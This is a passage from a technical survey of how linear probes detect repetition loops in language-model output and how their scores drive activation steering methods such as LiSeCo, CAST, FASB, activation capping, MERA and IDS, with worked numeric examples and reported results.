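De Negri and colleagues labelled responses with legitimate repetition, such as the brute-force searches mentioned earlier, as healthy, but did not test separately whether the probes can tell this repetition from loops. Even if the overall false-alarm rate is low, it may be higher for someone who works mostly with tables, enumerations or code.

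### Adding up weak evidence

An alarm that fires on a single high token score ignores a run of scores that are each only slightly raised. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method from industrial quality control for noticing such a shift. *Circular Reasoning* applies it to statement loops in reasoning models, using the linear classifier that separates looping from normal states so well. For each sentence i, the method averages the last-layer activations and computes the classifier's total before the sigmoid, xᵢ = w·h̄ᵢ + b. It then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

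Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The reference value r is the average score in normal reasoning. A sentence scoring above r raises the running sum, and one scoring below r lowers it. The sum never drops below zero, so a long stretch of low scores can't offset a later rise. The alarm fires once the sum has stayed above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

Suppose r = −1, h = 3 and p = 3, and seven sentences score −1.5, 0.5, −2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The running sum is then 0, 1.5, 0.5, 1.7, 3.3, 4.7 and 6.5. The second sentence raises the sum to 1.5, but the low score of the third brings it back down to 0.5. The last four scores are all moderately high, so the sum keeps growing. It crosses the threshold h at the fifth sentence, and the alarm fires at the seventh, the third in a row above the threshold.

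There is some evidence of a real change for the sum to detect. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups by their activations. In the cases they plotted, the sequence of groups began to repeat before the wording did, as the model restated the same doubts in different words.

Across eight reasoning models, the method raised an alarm before the repetition on 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement that the sum stay high for several sentences, that rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

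Those rates are surprisingly high, given that the paper sets h at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum observed on a calibration set of 50 normal responses. If the calibration responses resembled the test responses, a threshold above all of them should give false alarms on at most roughly 2% of new responses. The two sets probably weren't similar enough.

The choice of r may also contribute. If r is the average score of normal text, normal text pushes the sum neither up nor down on average, so the sum can wander upwards by chance as a response gets longer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) instead sets r halfway between the average scores of normal and failing text, so normal text pulls the sum back towards zero.

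Itkin's experiments also suggest that adding up scores across tokens matters less than scoring each token well. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a linear detector took 31 tokens to detect that a model had begun to make claims its sources did not support. A recurrent network, which accumulates evidence across tokens, took 11 to 13. Accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement, and better scores for each token accounted for most of the rest. These delays cover only the onsets that the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. De Negri and colleagues tried a simpler method on loops, waiting for 16 or 64 consecutive flags and lowering the threshold to match, but the first alarm came no earlier.

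### Two leads that cannot be compared

The CUSUM lead of 1,500 tokens isn't directly comparable to PREWARN's leads of 137 and 172. The CUSUM lead is an average over successful early alarms only, so late alarms and missed loops cannot lower it. PREWARN's leads are medians over every loop the probe flagged, including those it flagged late.

The studies also define onset differently. Duan and colleagues use a rule to identify where the text begins to repeat, so any earlier text that makes the same points in different words adds to the lead. De Negri's annotators mark the first token of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible, and could well have placed the onset somewhere in that earlier text.

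Thresholds matter at least as much. On Llama, moving from a 1% to a 10% false-alarm budget shifted the same frozen probe's median first alarm by more than 600 tokens, and the CUSUM method allows two to three times as many false alarms as the 10% budget. An alarm that fires by chance near the start of a response also counts as a very early warning if the response later loops. PREWARN uses random alarms to measure how often this happens, but the CUSUM results have no such baseline.

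Duan and colleagues studied reasoning models that always chose the most probable next token, on puzzles selected to cause loops. De Negri and colleagues instead sampled chat models' answers to more ordinary prompts. The typical loop in those answers began within the first 400 to 1,100 tokens, so even a perfect probe could not have warned of it 1,500 tokens ahead.

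## How does a probe's score become a change to the activations?

A probe's score can flag a problem, but to change what the model writes next, a system has to turn that score into a vector it can add to an activation. The probe's weights give the vector's direction, so the methods below differ mainly in how far they move the activation and whether that distance depends on the score.

### Subtracting a fixed multiple

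The simplest rule subtracts the same multiple of the weights at every token:

h′ = h − c·w

The strength c is chosen in advance. The rule lowers the probe's total by the same amount for every activation, because w·h′ = w·h − c|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. For a toy probe with two weights, w = (3, 4), no constant, and c = 0.2, |w|² is 25, so the total falls by 5. The activation (1, 1) starts with a total of 7 and ends at 2, which still gives a score of 0.88, so this strength is too weak for it. An activation with a total of −2 already scored only 0.12 and needed little change, but the rule lowers its total by 5 as well.

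Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied this rule to toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe on some 560,000 online comments, using last-layer activations averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's weights from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Retraining the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score to 0.208, so a single subtraction achieved most of the reduction that retraining did.

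Subtracting c·w works at the last layer because the model rates each candidate token by multiplying the final activation with a vector for that token. The subtraction lowers the rating of every token whose vector points the same way as w. For the toxicity probe, the closest tokens are nearly all swear words, so the subtraction acts much like a fixed penalty on a list of words. When Lee and colleagues subtracted a related vector, taken from the model's own weights, the most likely continuation of "Holy" changed from an expletive to "Cow". A penalty like this seems less promising for loops or drift, because no fixed list of words marks them. A loop may repeat "sailors" in one passage and something else in the next.

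A single vector may be too narrow even for toxicity. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, suspected that a single probe mostly reflects the most common kinds of toxicity in its training data. Their data had 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 attacks on people's identity and 478 threats. They trained a separate vector for each kind, plus one for toxic comments that fit none of them, and at each token picked the vector closest to the current activations. The table shows the toxicity of GPT-2 Large's continuations, grouped by the most prominent kind of toxicity in the prompt. The method in the last column still uses a fixed strength.

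| Kind of prompt | Unsteered | One vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The single vector achieved its smallest reduction on identity attacks, which fits the suspicion. But insults were plentiful in the training data, and separate vectors still helped with them about as much as with threats, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The catch-all vector was essential. Overall toxicity was 0.140 with all five vectors at a fixed strength and 0.274 without the catch-all, worse than the single vector's 0.224. Varying the strength from token to token lowered toxicity further, to 0.089.

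Both studies measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, not on the detoxified continuations. Their figures show that steering did little harm to the model's predictions on ordinary prose, but would not reveal repetition in those continuations.

### Following the gradient

A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. Gradient guidance calculates this for the probe's score and moves the activation in the direction that lowers it. For a logistic probe applied to the same activation, the gradient is

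∇s = s(1 − s)·w

The gradient of the score always lies along w, so using it changes only the size of the step. That size is wrong for steering because the sigmoid is almost flat far from the boundary, so an activation deep inside the region to avoid gets a much smaller push than one on the boundary. At a score of 0.5, the factor s(1 − s) is 0.25. For the toy activation with a total of 7, the score is 0.999 and the factor is about 0.0009, which makes the push about 275 times smaller.

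Using the logit, w·h + b, instead of the sigmoid's output avoids this because the logit's gradient is w everywhere. Another option is to increase ln(1 − s), the log of the probability that the text is good. Its gradient is −s·w, which is close to full size when the probe scores the text as bad (s near 1) and shrinks as s falls.

Dathathri and colleagues, whose Plug and Play method dates from 2019, got around the problem by rescaling. Their update is

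ΔH ← ΔH + α·g / |g|^γ, with g = ∇ ln p(a | H + ΔH)

where a is the wanted attribute, α is the step size and ΔH is the accumulated change. In their sentiment and toxicity experiments γ was 1, which divides the gradient by its own length, so a flat stretch of the sigmoid doesn't shrink the step. If a linear probe read the very activation being changed, this would be the fixed subtraction again, at much greater cost.

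The gradient is worth computing only if something nonlinear lies between the change and the classifier, as it does in Plug and Play. H is the record of keys and values, the vectors that each layer stores for earlier tokens and that attention uses to produce the next one. The classifier reads the model's output, several layers away from most of that record. Before sampling each token, the system runs the model forward to get the classifier's estimate, runs it backward to get the gradient, and adjusts the record, repeating these steps three to ten times. Changing the record alters how the model uses text it has already written, which Dathathri and colleagues describe as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". That could matter for loops, where the text already written causes the problem.

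Human judges found the intended sentiment in 39.6% of GPT-2 samples steered with this method, compared with 19.3% of unsteered samples, but rated the steered samples less fluent (2.79 out of 5, compared with 3.54). Steering reduced toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% when the prompts were strings optimised to provoke racist output. When the prompts only named an ethnic or religious group, the rate of toxic continuations fell for two groups (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) and rose for the third (from 8% to 10%). When a related version of the method took steps that were too large, the text collapsed into a single repeated word.

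Neither the weights nor the gradient is sure to work as a push. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried both, among seven ways of choosing a direction, to make a model answer more questions correctly, and none produced a consistent change in a small test. ("Looped" there refers to models that reuse their own layers, not to repetitive text.)

### The smallest change that is enough

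In LiSeCo, the user first chooses an acceptable probe score, and the method then calculates how far to move the activation to reach it.

Cheng and Amo Alonso use a probe without the constant b, so the score is σ(w·h). For a threshold τ, they look for the shortest change θ that brings the score within it:

minimise |θ|² subject to σ(w·(h + θ)) ≤ τ

As with the boundary of the region to avoid, this is equivalent to

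w·h + w·θ ≤ ln(τ / (1 − τ))

If w·h already satisfies this, the shortest change is no change at all. Otherwise, split θ into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes θ longer but contributes nothing to w·θ, so the shortest change has none of it, and θ = k·w for some number k. Going beyond the threshold would also add length, so the best change stops exactly on it:

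w·h + k|w|² = ln(τ / (1 − τ))

Solving for k gives the rule:

θ = [ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − w·h]·w / |w|² if σ(w·h) > τ, and θ = 0 otherwise

The activation moves to the nearest point on the boundary of the allowed region, and only its component along w changes.

For the toy probe, let w = (3, 4), h = (1, 1) and τ = 0.1. The logit is 3 + 4 = 7 and the target logit is ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197, so the logit must change by −9.197. Dividing this change by |w|² = 25 gives k = −0.368, and multiplying k by w gives an activation change of about (−1.10, −1.47). The new activation is about (−0.10, −0.47), which has a logit of −2.197 and the target score of 0.1.

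LiSeCo still subtracts a multiple of w, but it calculates the strength separately for each activation. Here the strength is 0.368, nearly twice the 0.2 that was too weak before. The activation with a total of −2 is just over the threshold, so LiSeCo moves it a distance of 0.04, whereas the fixed rule moved it a distance of 1.

In the toy example, tightening τ from 0.1 to 0.005 makes the change only a third longer, from 1.84 to 2.46, because the target logit falls by only about 3. A threshold of exactly zero would require an infinitely large change. The method also accepts a range with a lower limit, and it raises scores below that limit using the same formula. A user could therefore use it to make text more toxic as easily as less toxic.

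Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider the opposite problem, in which the user caps the length of the change and the method lowers the score as far as that cap allows. The solution is to push by the full permitted length along the line of the weights, which amounts to the fixed subtraction. The fixed subtraction therefore lowers the score as far as possible for a given size of change, but it doesn't guarantee a particular score. LiSeCo makes the smallest change that brings the score within a set limit, so its push has no maximum size and is largest for the activations that its probe rates worst.

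### One layer at a time

A change at one layer of a model affects all the later ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso first treat all the steered layers as a single problem, in which every layer's score must stay within the limits while the sum of the squared changes is minimized. A well-chosen change at layer 9 might also bring layer 10's score within its limits, so that layer 10 needs no change of its own.

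Solving this version exactly is impractical. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last layer, but the layers are nonlinear in ways that rule out a simple formula. It would also require a backward pass through the model for every token, which is what makes Plug and Play slow, and it still might not find the best solution.

LiSeCo therefore treats each layer separately. It scores the activation leaving a steered layer with that layer's own probe, then applies the formula. The next layer computes its output from the altered activation, and that output is scored in turn. Each score still ends up within its limits, but the total disturbance may be larger than necessary because no layer's change accounts for how later layers will transform it. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) tries to account for some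 of these later effects by approximating the layers as linear, which allows an efficient calculation over the whole sequence of layers.

LiSeCo works best on roughly the last two thirds of the layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso used it to switch Llama-3-8B from English to Spanish, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that the output was Spanish. The average was 0.987 when they steered every layer from layer 8 onwards, 0.783 when they steered only the middle layer, and 0.44 or less when they steered only the first or only the last. Steering the earliest layers as well brought no further gain on Llama and made the text less natural.

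### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the score that a steered layer's probe gives the current token, not the text.

Cheng and Amo Alonso's condition for extending it to the text has an exact form. If a is the scorer that judges the output, the probe would have to satisfy, for every possible activation h at the steered layer,

σ(w·h) = a(what the remaining layers produce from h)

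The left side is one weighted sum and a sigmoid, while the right side is a stack of nonlinear layers followed by another classifier. The two may agree well on the activations that the model normally produces, and a test on held-out examples can only check those. But steering changes activations to values the model did not produce, and the probe may have had no training examples near them.

In single-layer tests on Gemma-2-2b, steering only the first, middle or last layer met the constraint at that layer each time, but the average probability of Spanish never rose above 0.46. Steering every layer from layer 8 onwards raised it to 0.92.

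### Tests on three models

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B. They trained the toxicity probes on 30,000 online comments and the sentiment probes on 30,000 reviews and tweets, using the activation of each text's last token. The language probes needed only about 2,000 sentences. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and close to 100% for language.

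The first test checked the guarantee. For target ranges from about 0.01 to about 0.99, the scores of the steered activations fell within the target range in every model and task. This confirms little more than that the software implements the formula correctly, since the same probes had determined the changes.

In the second test, the models continued ten-word prompts for up to 100 tokens, and separate classifiers judged the results. In every model, the share of toxic or negative continuations fell with the target score, but never to zero. A user can therefore adjust how often such text appears by changing the target, but a target of 0.01 does not mean that 1% of the continuations will be toxic. Language was the only attribute that could be steered over the whole range. LiSeCo removed negativity about as well as *Linear-AcT*, which learns a map from unwanted activations to wanted ones, and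 better than simple activation addition. It also kept perplexity close to that of the unmodified models.

Steering changed sentiment over a wider range than toxicity, although the toxicity probes were more accurate. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much steering will change the text. The text results are also somewhat circular, because the classifiers that judged toxicity and sentiment also supplied the labels for training the probes, so the tests cannot reveal the classifiers' mistakes.

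### Unfamiliar text

LiSeCo's probes can only be as good as their training data, so Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested the switch to Spanish on kinds of English prompt unlike that data. They used 100 poems, 100 passages from the European Parliament's proceedings and 100 pieces of computer code, and set the upper limit on the English score to 0.005. The table shows the average probability that the output was Spanish.

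| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The change had little effect on Llama and Mistral except on code, where they still wrote most of their comments in Spanish. Gemma got steadily worse. It often wrote in another Romance language, and in one example it continued a list of numbers with code comments in Portuguese. The probe had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so an activation that leads to Portuguese may well lie on the Spanish side of its boundary. If so, the method's guarantee held even though the text was in the wrong language.

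A probe for degenerate text could fail in the same way. If all its bad examples are loops and garble, activations that lead to fluent nonsense may lie in the allowed region, and steering away from loops or garble could produce fluent nonsense instead. Cheng and Amo Alonso did not test LiSeCo on degenerate text, and they used the unfamiliar prompts only on the language task, the easiest of their three.

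### Preventing and rescuing

Cheng and Amo Alonso observed that LiSeCo works less well once the prompt already has the unwanted property. They call it a "preemptive, rather than retroactive" mechanism. Gemma in particular often wrote several more English words before switching to Spanish. One continuation about flights to Honolulu is in English until "You can also take a vuelo de avión" and then continues in Spanish.

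The delay makes sense because the method changes the activation of only the token that the model is currently generating. It leaves the earlier prompt alone, so attention still draws on the keys and values of English words, whose influence weakens only as Spanish words accumulate after them.

For the toxicity and sentiment tests, Cheng and Amo Alonso kept only prompts that were not themselves toxic or negative, half of which had led the unmodified model to an unwanted continuation. The results therefore show how well LiSeCo stops a text from turning bad, but hardly measure its ability to rescue one that already has, which is harder. A repetition loop, which reinforces itself, is a harder case than an English prompt. This kind of correction would have its best chance in the few hundred tokens before the loop begins, where the early-warning probes of De Negri and colleagues sometimes give a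 warning.

### Probes in language flow models

In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer generation with a probe but don't use it as a classifier. They use language flow models, which produce all the tokens of a text together instead of one after another. Generation starts from random noise. At each step, the model predicts the clean text from the current noisy version and moves that version part of the way towards the prediction.

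The probe is a small neural network attached to one of the model's early layers. It learns to predict the same clean text, but from much less computation, so its prediction is worse. The method then moves the main prediction further away from the probe's:

x_guided = x_main + (λ − 1)(x_main − x_probe)

At λ = 1, the guided prediction is the same as the main prediction. If the main prediction for some coordinate is 0.8 and the probe's is 0.5, then λ = 2 gives 1.1. The guided prediction exaggerates the difference that the later layers make to the probe's early prediction. The method uses no labels for good and bad text and defines no region to avoid. The probe is useful because it is a poor predictor. If it reads from a layer too close to the end of the model, the two predictions nearly coincide and there is little difference to exaggerate.

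On ELF-L, a model with 652 million parameters, the guidance lowered the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 Large from 38 to 23. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so Dilip and colleagues made the comparison at equal entropy, a measure of how varied the words are. The guidance added about 2% to the computation at each step.

Dilip and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with versions of the model saved earlier in training. Flow models go through an early phase in which they repeat the same phrases over and over, and only versions saved in that phase were useful as the weak predictor. Later versions, though closer to the finished model, made the guided text collapse. Dilip and colleagues infer that the guidance works by pulling the text away from that repetitive state, which suggests a possible link to loops. They tested this on saved versions of the model, not on the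 probes, and they say that the reasons guidance works remain poorly understood.

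## How does the probe decide when to steer and how hard?

A steering vector added at the same strength to every token also changes text that had nothing wrong with it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues measured this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), using a vector that makes chat models refuse requests. Without steering, the small model Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 46% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. With constant steering, it refused every harmful request but also 96% of harmless ones, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. The same strength can also be too high for some requests and too low for others. Under constant steering, a second model, Danube 3, refused 46% of harmless requests but failed to refuse 23% of harmful ones.

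*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing steering strength as largely heuristic. It suggests first finding the largest strength that does not make the text clearly degenerate, then searching below that limit for the best tradeoff between steering effect and text quality. This still sets the same strength for every text, whereas the methods below use the activations to determine whether to steer, how hard, or both.

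### Testing the prompt

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, is the remedy that Lee, Padhi and colleagues propose. It uses a condition vector c to test the prompt and a separate behaviour vector v to steer. Both come from contrasting examples: harmful and harmless prompts for c, refusals and compliant answers for v. While the model reads the prompt, CAST takes the activation h at one layer and computes its cosine similarity with its own projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c:

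h′ = h + α·v if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

CAST tests the prompt only once. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds αv at every later token, with the strength α fixed in advance. A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold θ, and whether the similarity must be above or below θ. Good thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for one model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for another, so each model needs its own search.

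With conditional steering, Qwen refused 91% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Across seven models, constant steering made the models refuse 46% to 99% of harmless requests, compared with 2% to 7% under conditional steering.

Testing the prompt works for harmful requests because they are usually recognisable before the model answers. A repetition loop begins in the answer, so CAST would have to predict it from the prompt alone.

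### Watching the answer and rewinding

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, test the answer as the model writes it. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), reads attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. They train a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and keep the 24 most accurate. The weights of each probe also serve as the steering vector for its head. Generation then works as follows:

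1. Generate a token, and average the 24 probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong. Call this average p.
2. If p is no higher than a threshold β, or the answer has fewer than ten tokens, go on to the next token.
3. Otherwise, delete the last ten tokens and set the strength to r = α·p.
4. Generate the rest of the answer, adding r times the steering vector at each of the 24 heads for every token. Run no further tests.

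With β = 0.4 and α = 60, the steering strength jumps from zero to 24 as soon as p passes the threshold. It then stays the same for the rest of the answer, even if the new text no longer needs steering.

The main test used LLaMA2-7B-chat and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Judge models classified each answer as true or not and as informative or not. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

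| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Steer every answer at a fixed strength | 76.1% |
| Steer only flagged answers, at a fixed strength | 82.1% |
| Full method | 80.6% |
| Full method without rewinding | 62.1% |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.6% |
| Rewind to the start of the answer | 81.6% |
| Check the complete answer, then start again | 82.0% |

Limiting fixed-strength steering to flagged answers raised the score by 6 points. Making the strength proportional to p lowered the score slightly but helped on the multiple-choice version of the test. Rewinding made the largest difference. Without it, the score fell below that of the unsteered model, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after detection comes too late.

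However, the unsteered score may be too high a baseline. The unsteered model's answers were informative 99.5% of the time. When the researchers raised β to 0.9, where the method should rarely act, the rate was 84.4%, and it was the same when they cut α to 2. Something other than steering, perhaps a difference in how they generated or judged the answers, seems to lower the rate by about 15 points. If so, the proper baseline is nearer 55%, and steering without rewinding does help, though much less than steering with rewinding.

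Steering too hard has a clearer drawback. At α = 100, 98% of answers were true but only 19% were informative, since a model can avoid falsehoods by giving no useful answer.

Rewinding ten tokens would often be too little to remove a loop. On Mistral, the frozen early-warning probe typically raised its first alarm 108 tokens after the loop began, so a system would have to delete at least that many tokens to remove the repeated text.

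### Pushing only as far as a threshold

CAST and FASB set the steering strength once per answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recalculate it at every token. They had models answer questions in their default role and as 275 characters, such as consultants and ghosts. The assistant axis is the average activation in the default role minus the average across the characters. When a conversation moves the activations towards the character end of this axis, the model becomes more likely to respond harmfully.

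Activation capping puts a floor τ under the activation's projection onto the axis v:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ = 5. An activation with a projection of 7 stays where it is. One with a projection of 4.9 moves by 0.1, and one with a projection of 2 moves by 3.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of default and in-character responses. They applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character willing to misbehave, by nearly 60%. Performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline. They chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the method's benefits.

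The floor is close to the average projection of a default assistant response, so the cap probably changes many ordinary responses too. Benchmark scores presumably didn't drop much because most of those changes are small.

In the Typhoon installation, returning to the assistant role is a failure, so the cap would have to set a ceiling instead of a floor. Replacing min with max in the formula makes this change.

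Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use a similar floor to keep text coherent. They train an adapter that makes a model describe a hidden behaviour it acquired in earlier training. Pushing the activations towards that behaviour can make the model perform it instead of describing it, for example by answering in French. They therefore penalise activations that fall too low along a direction associated with coherent English. The floor applies only during training. In a test on one data set, steering with the same components during generation did not reproduce the result.

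### Calibrating the threshold and abstaining

Capping uses the same calculation as LiSeCo, which applies either no push or the smallest one needed, but with a different direction and threshold. *RAPTOR* (2026) also sets its steering strength this way, using a probe's logit. All three methods need a good threshold. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, choose their threshold by measuring whether steering helps.

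Their method is called Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention, or MERA. A linear probe at each layer predicts the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At every token and layer, MERA applies the same rule as LiSeCo to this prediction, with a threshold that calibration selects in four steps:

1. Take N labelled questions that played no part in training the probes, and measure the unsteered model's accuracy on them.
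2. Steer the model with each of K candidate thresholds, and record the change in accuracy.
3. Keep only the thresholds whose gain exceeds a safety margin, b = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N), where δ is the accepted risk of mistaking luck for a real gain.
4. Use the threshold with the largest gain. If none is left, do not steer on this task.

MERA can therefore abstain at a single token, when the predicted error is already low, or on a whole task. Its rule for abstaining on whole tasks is cautious. With ten candidates and δ = 0.01, the margin is 8.7 percentage points for 500 calibration questions and 2.8 for 5,000, so steering that reliably raised accuracy by five points would usually go unused with only 500 questions.

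Hedström and colleagues tested six small models on five classification tasks, with two ways of reading off the answer. They report each gain as a share of the largest possible gain, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% counts as +0.5, and each loss as a share of the original accuracy, so −1 means no correct answers are left. Of the 60 results for MERA, 24 were gains of up to +0.87, 34 were zero, and two were losses of 0.01. On professional-level exam questions, ten of the twelve results were zero. Adding a logistic probe's weights without calibration gave results from +0.88 to −1.00, so calibration removed nearly all the harm, largely by not steering the model.

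The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the calibration questions, and it covers only accuracy on questions with fixed answers, which is what was measured in calibration. Hedström and colleagues did not test fluency. Using MERA to steer away from degenerate text would require a reliable score for text quality in place of accuracy.

In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), another reason to abstain is that the steering data may not cover the prompt. The paper's gate compares the prompt's activation with a reference set, weakens steering for unusual prompts, and turns it off for any prompt more unusual than every reference prompt. The gate could complement MERA, whose calibration gives no information about unfamiliar prompts.

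### Staying within the normal range

A threshold controls the activation's position along one direction, but the new activation may still be unlike any that the model normally produces. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, IDS, that limits the steering strength to prevent this.

Its inputs are activations from the last token of prompts on which the model does or does not show the wanted behaviour. The steering vector v is the difference of their means. IDS compresses the activations to a few dimensions that retain 40% of their variation, then measures how far a compressed activation x lies from the target class:

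d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where μ is the mean of the target class and Σ is its covariance, which measures how much the class varies in each direction. A step of a given length adds more distance in directions where the class varies little. The limit ε is the distance from μ within which 95% of the target examples fall.

IDS steers only at layers where v separates the two classes well. At each token, it chooses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within ε, which it finds directly by solving a quadratic equation. If no strength along v meets this limit, IDS uses the one that comes closest.

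In a two-dimensional example, the target class is centred on (4, 0) with a spread of 1 in each direction, ε is 2 and v is (1, 0), so the permitted region is a circle of radius 2 around (4, 0). IDS moves an activation at (0, 0) by 6, to the far edge of the circle. It moves an activation at (0, 3) by 4, to (4, 3), which is still outside the circle. It even moves an activation at the centre of the class, by 2. IDS therefore limits the push, but it has no test for leaving a healthy activation alone, and it steers even when no strength would bring the activation into the permitted region.

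Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on open-ended answers from six models. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer showed the desired behaviour. The steering score uses the same scale as MERA's results. The table gives averages over three data sets for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.33 | 4.1 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.36 | 4.5 |
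| MERA variant | −0.06 | 11.9 |

IDS had the highest average steering score on all six models. The MERA variant did worst on refusal prompts, where Llama's perplexity reached 27.5. One answer from Gemma-2-2B broke down into "Here" and fragments of the question. But Vogels and colleagues calibrated this variant's threshold once, on spam messages. The original MERA procedure calibrates on each task and might have applied no steering on refusals.

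IDS may have scored higher than fixed steering partly because it pushed harder. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the fixed push of 1. But strength alone doesn't explain the broken text. The MERA variant's average strength was almost the same on all three data sets (0.27 or 0.28), but perplexity was 18.1 on refusals and no higher than 6.1 on the others. This fits the premise of IDS that an activation's final position matters as well as how far it moved.

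### The five methods compared

| Method | What it reads | What triggers steering | What sets the size | If no safe push exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | The prompt, once | Similarity past a threshold | Fixed in advance | No provision |
| FASB | 24 attention heads, after each token | Average probe estimate above β | The estimate at the alarm, times α | No provision |
| Capping | Projection onto the assistant axis, at each token | Projection below the floor | Distance to the floor | No provision |
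| MERA | Predicted error, at each token and layer | Prediction above a calibrated threshold | Distance to the threshold | Does not steer on that task |
| IDS | Position relative to the target class, at each token | None; it always steers at the selected layers | Far edge of the normal range | Moves as close as it can |

Only MERA checks in advance whether steering improves the result, and it doesn't steer if there is no improvement. It checks each task as a whole, so even MERA can't detect individual responses that steering would make worse.

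### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 3% of responses fail, and a monitor flags all of them along with 5% of healthy responses, one of the false-alarm limits that De Negri and colleagues use. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags the 30 that fail and, on average, 48.5 of the 970 healthy ones. The system therefore steers 7.85% of all responses, and about 62% of the steered responses are healthy. If only 1% of responses failed, the healthy share would be 83%.

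Let g be the share of flagged failures that steering repairs, and d the share of flagged healthy responses that it spoils. Steering reduces the number of bad responses only if

48.5·d < 30·g, or d < 0.62·g

If steering repairs half the failures, it breaks even when it spoils 31% of the flagged healthy responses, since it then repairs about 15 responses and spoils about 15. The push has to be close to harmless on healthy text to be worth using. Without a monitor, the system would steer all 970 healthy responses and break even when it spoiled only 1.5% of them. The monitor therefore raises the break-even rate about twentyfold, but it does not make the push any safer.

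Capping and MERA have an advantage when a healthy response falls just past the threshold, because they give it only a tiny push. CAST would steer it at full strength, and FASB would rewrite its last ten tokens and steer everything after them. If the monitor is badly wrong about a healthy response, however, all four methods push it hard.

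## Can the probe choose among continuations instead?

A false alarm does much less harm if the system responds by drawing a new continuation instead of steering the activations. In the example at the end of the last section, a monitor wrongly flagged 48.5 healthy responses out of 1,000. Only 3% of all responses fail, so if the flagged prompts are no riskier than the rest, redrawing would replace about 3% of those healthy responses with failures. Steering that repaired half the failures would do more harm than good only if it spoiled more than 31% of the wrongly flagged responses.

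### How selection works

Selection uses the filtering introduced earlier, in which the system samples a continuation and samples again if the probe flags it. To avoid resampling forever, the system needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as keeping the candidate with the lowest probe score. If it samples several candidates at once, it can choose among the unflagged ones by probe score or by closeness to another target.

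Because the activations stay as they were, every candidate is text that the unmodified model could have written. Apart from the fallback, the accepted text follows the model's own distribution, restricted to passages that pass:

P(x | accepted) = P(x) / Z if x passes, and 0 otherwise

Z is the probability that a sampled passage passes the test. If one passing passage was twice as likely as another before the test, it still is afterwards. Selection therefore can't push the model into an unfamiliar state, but it can only return passages the model could already have written.

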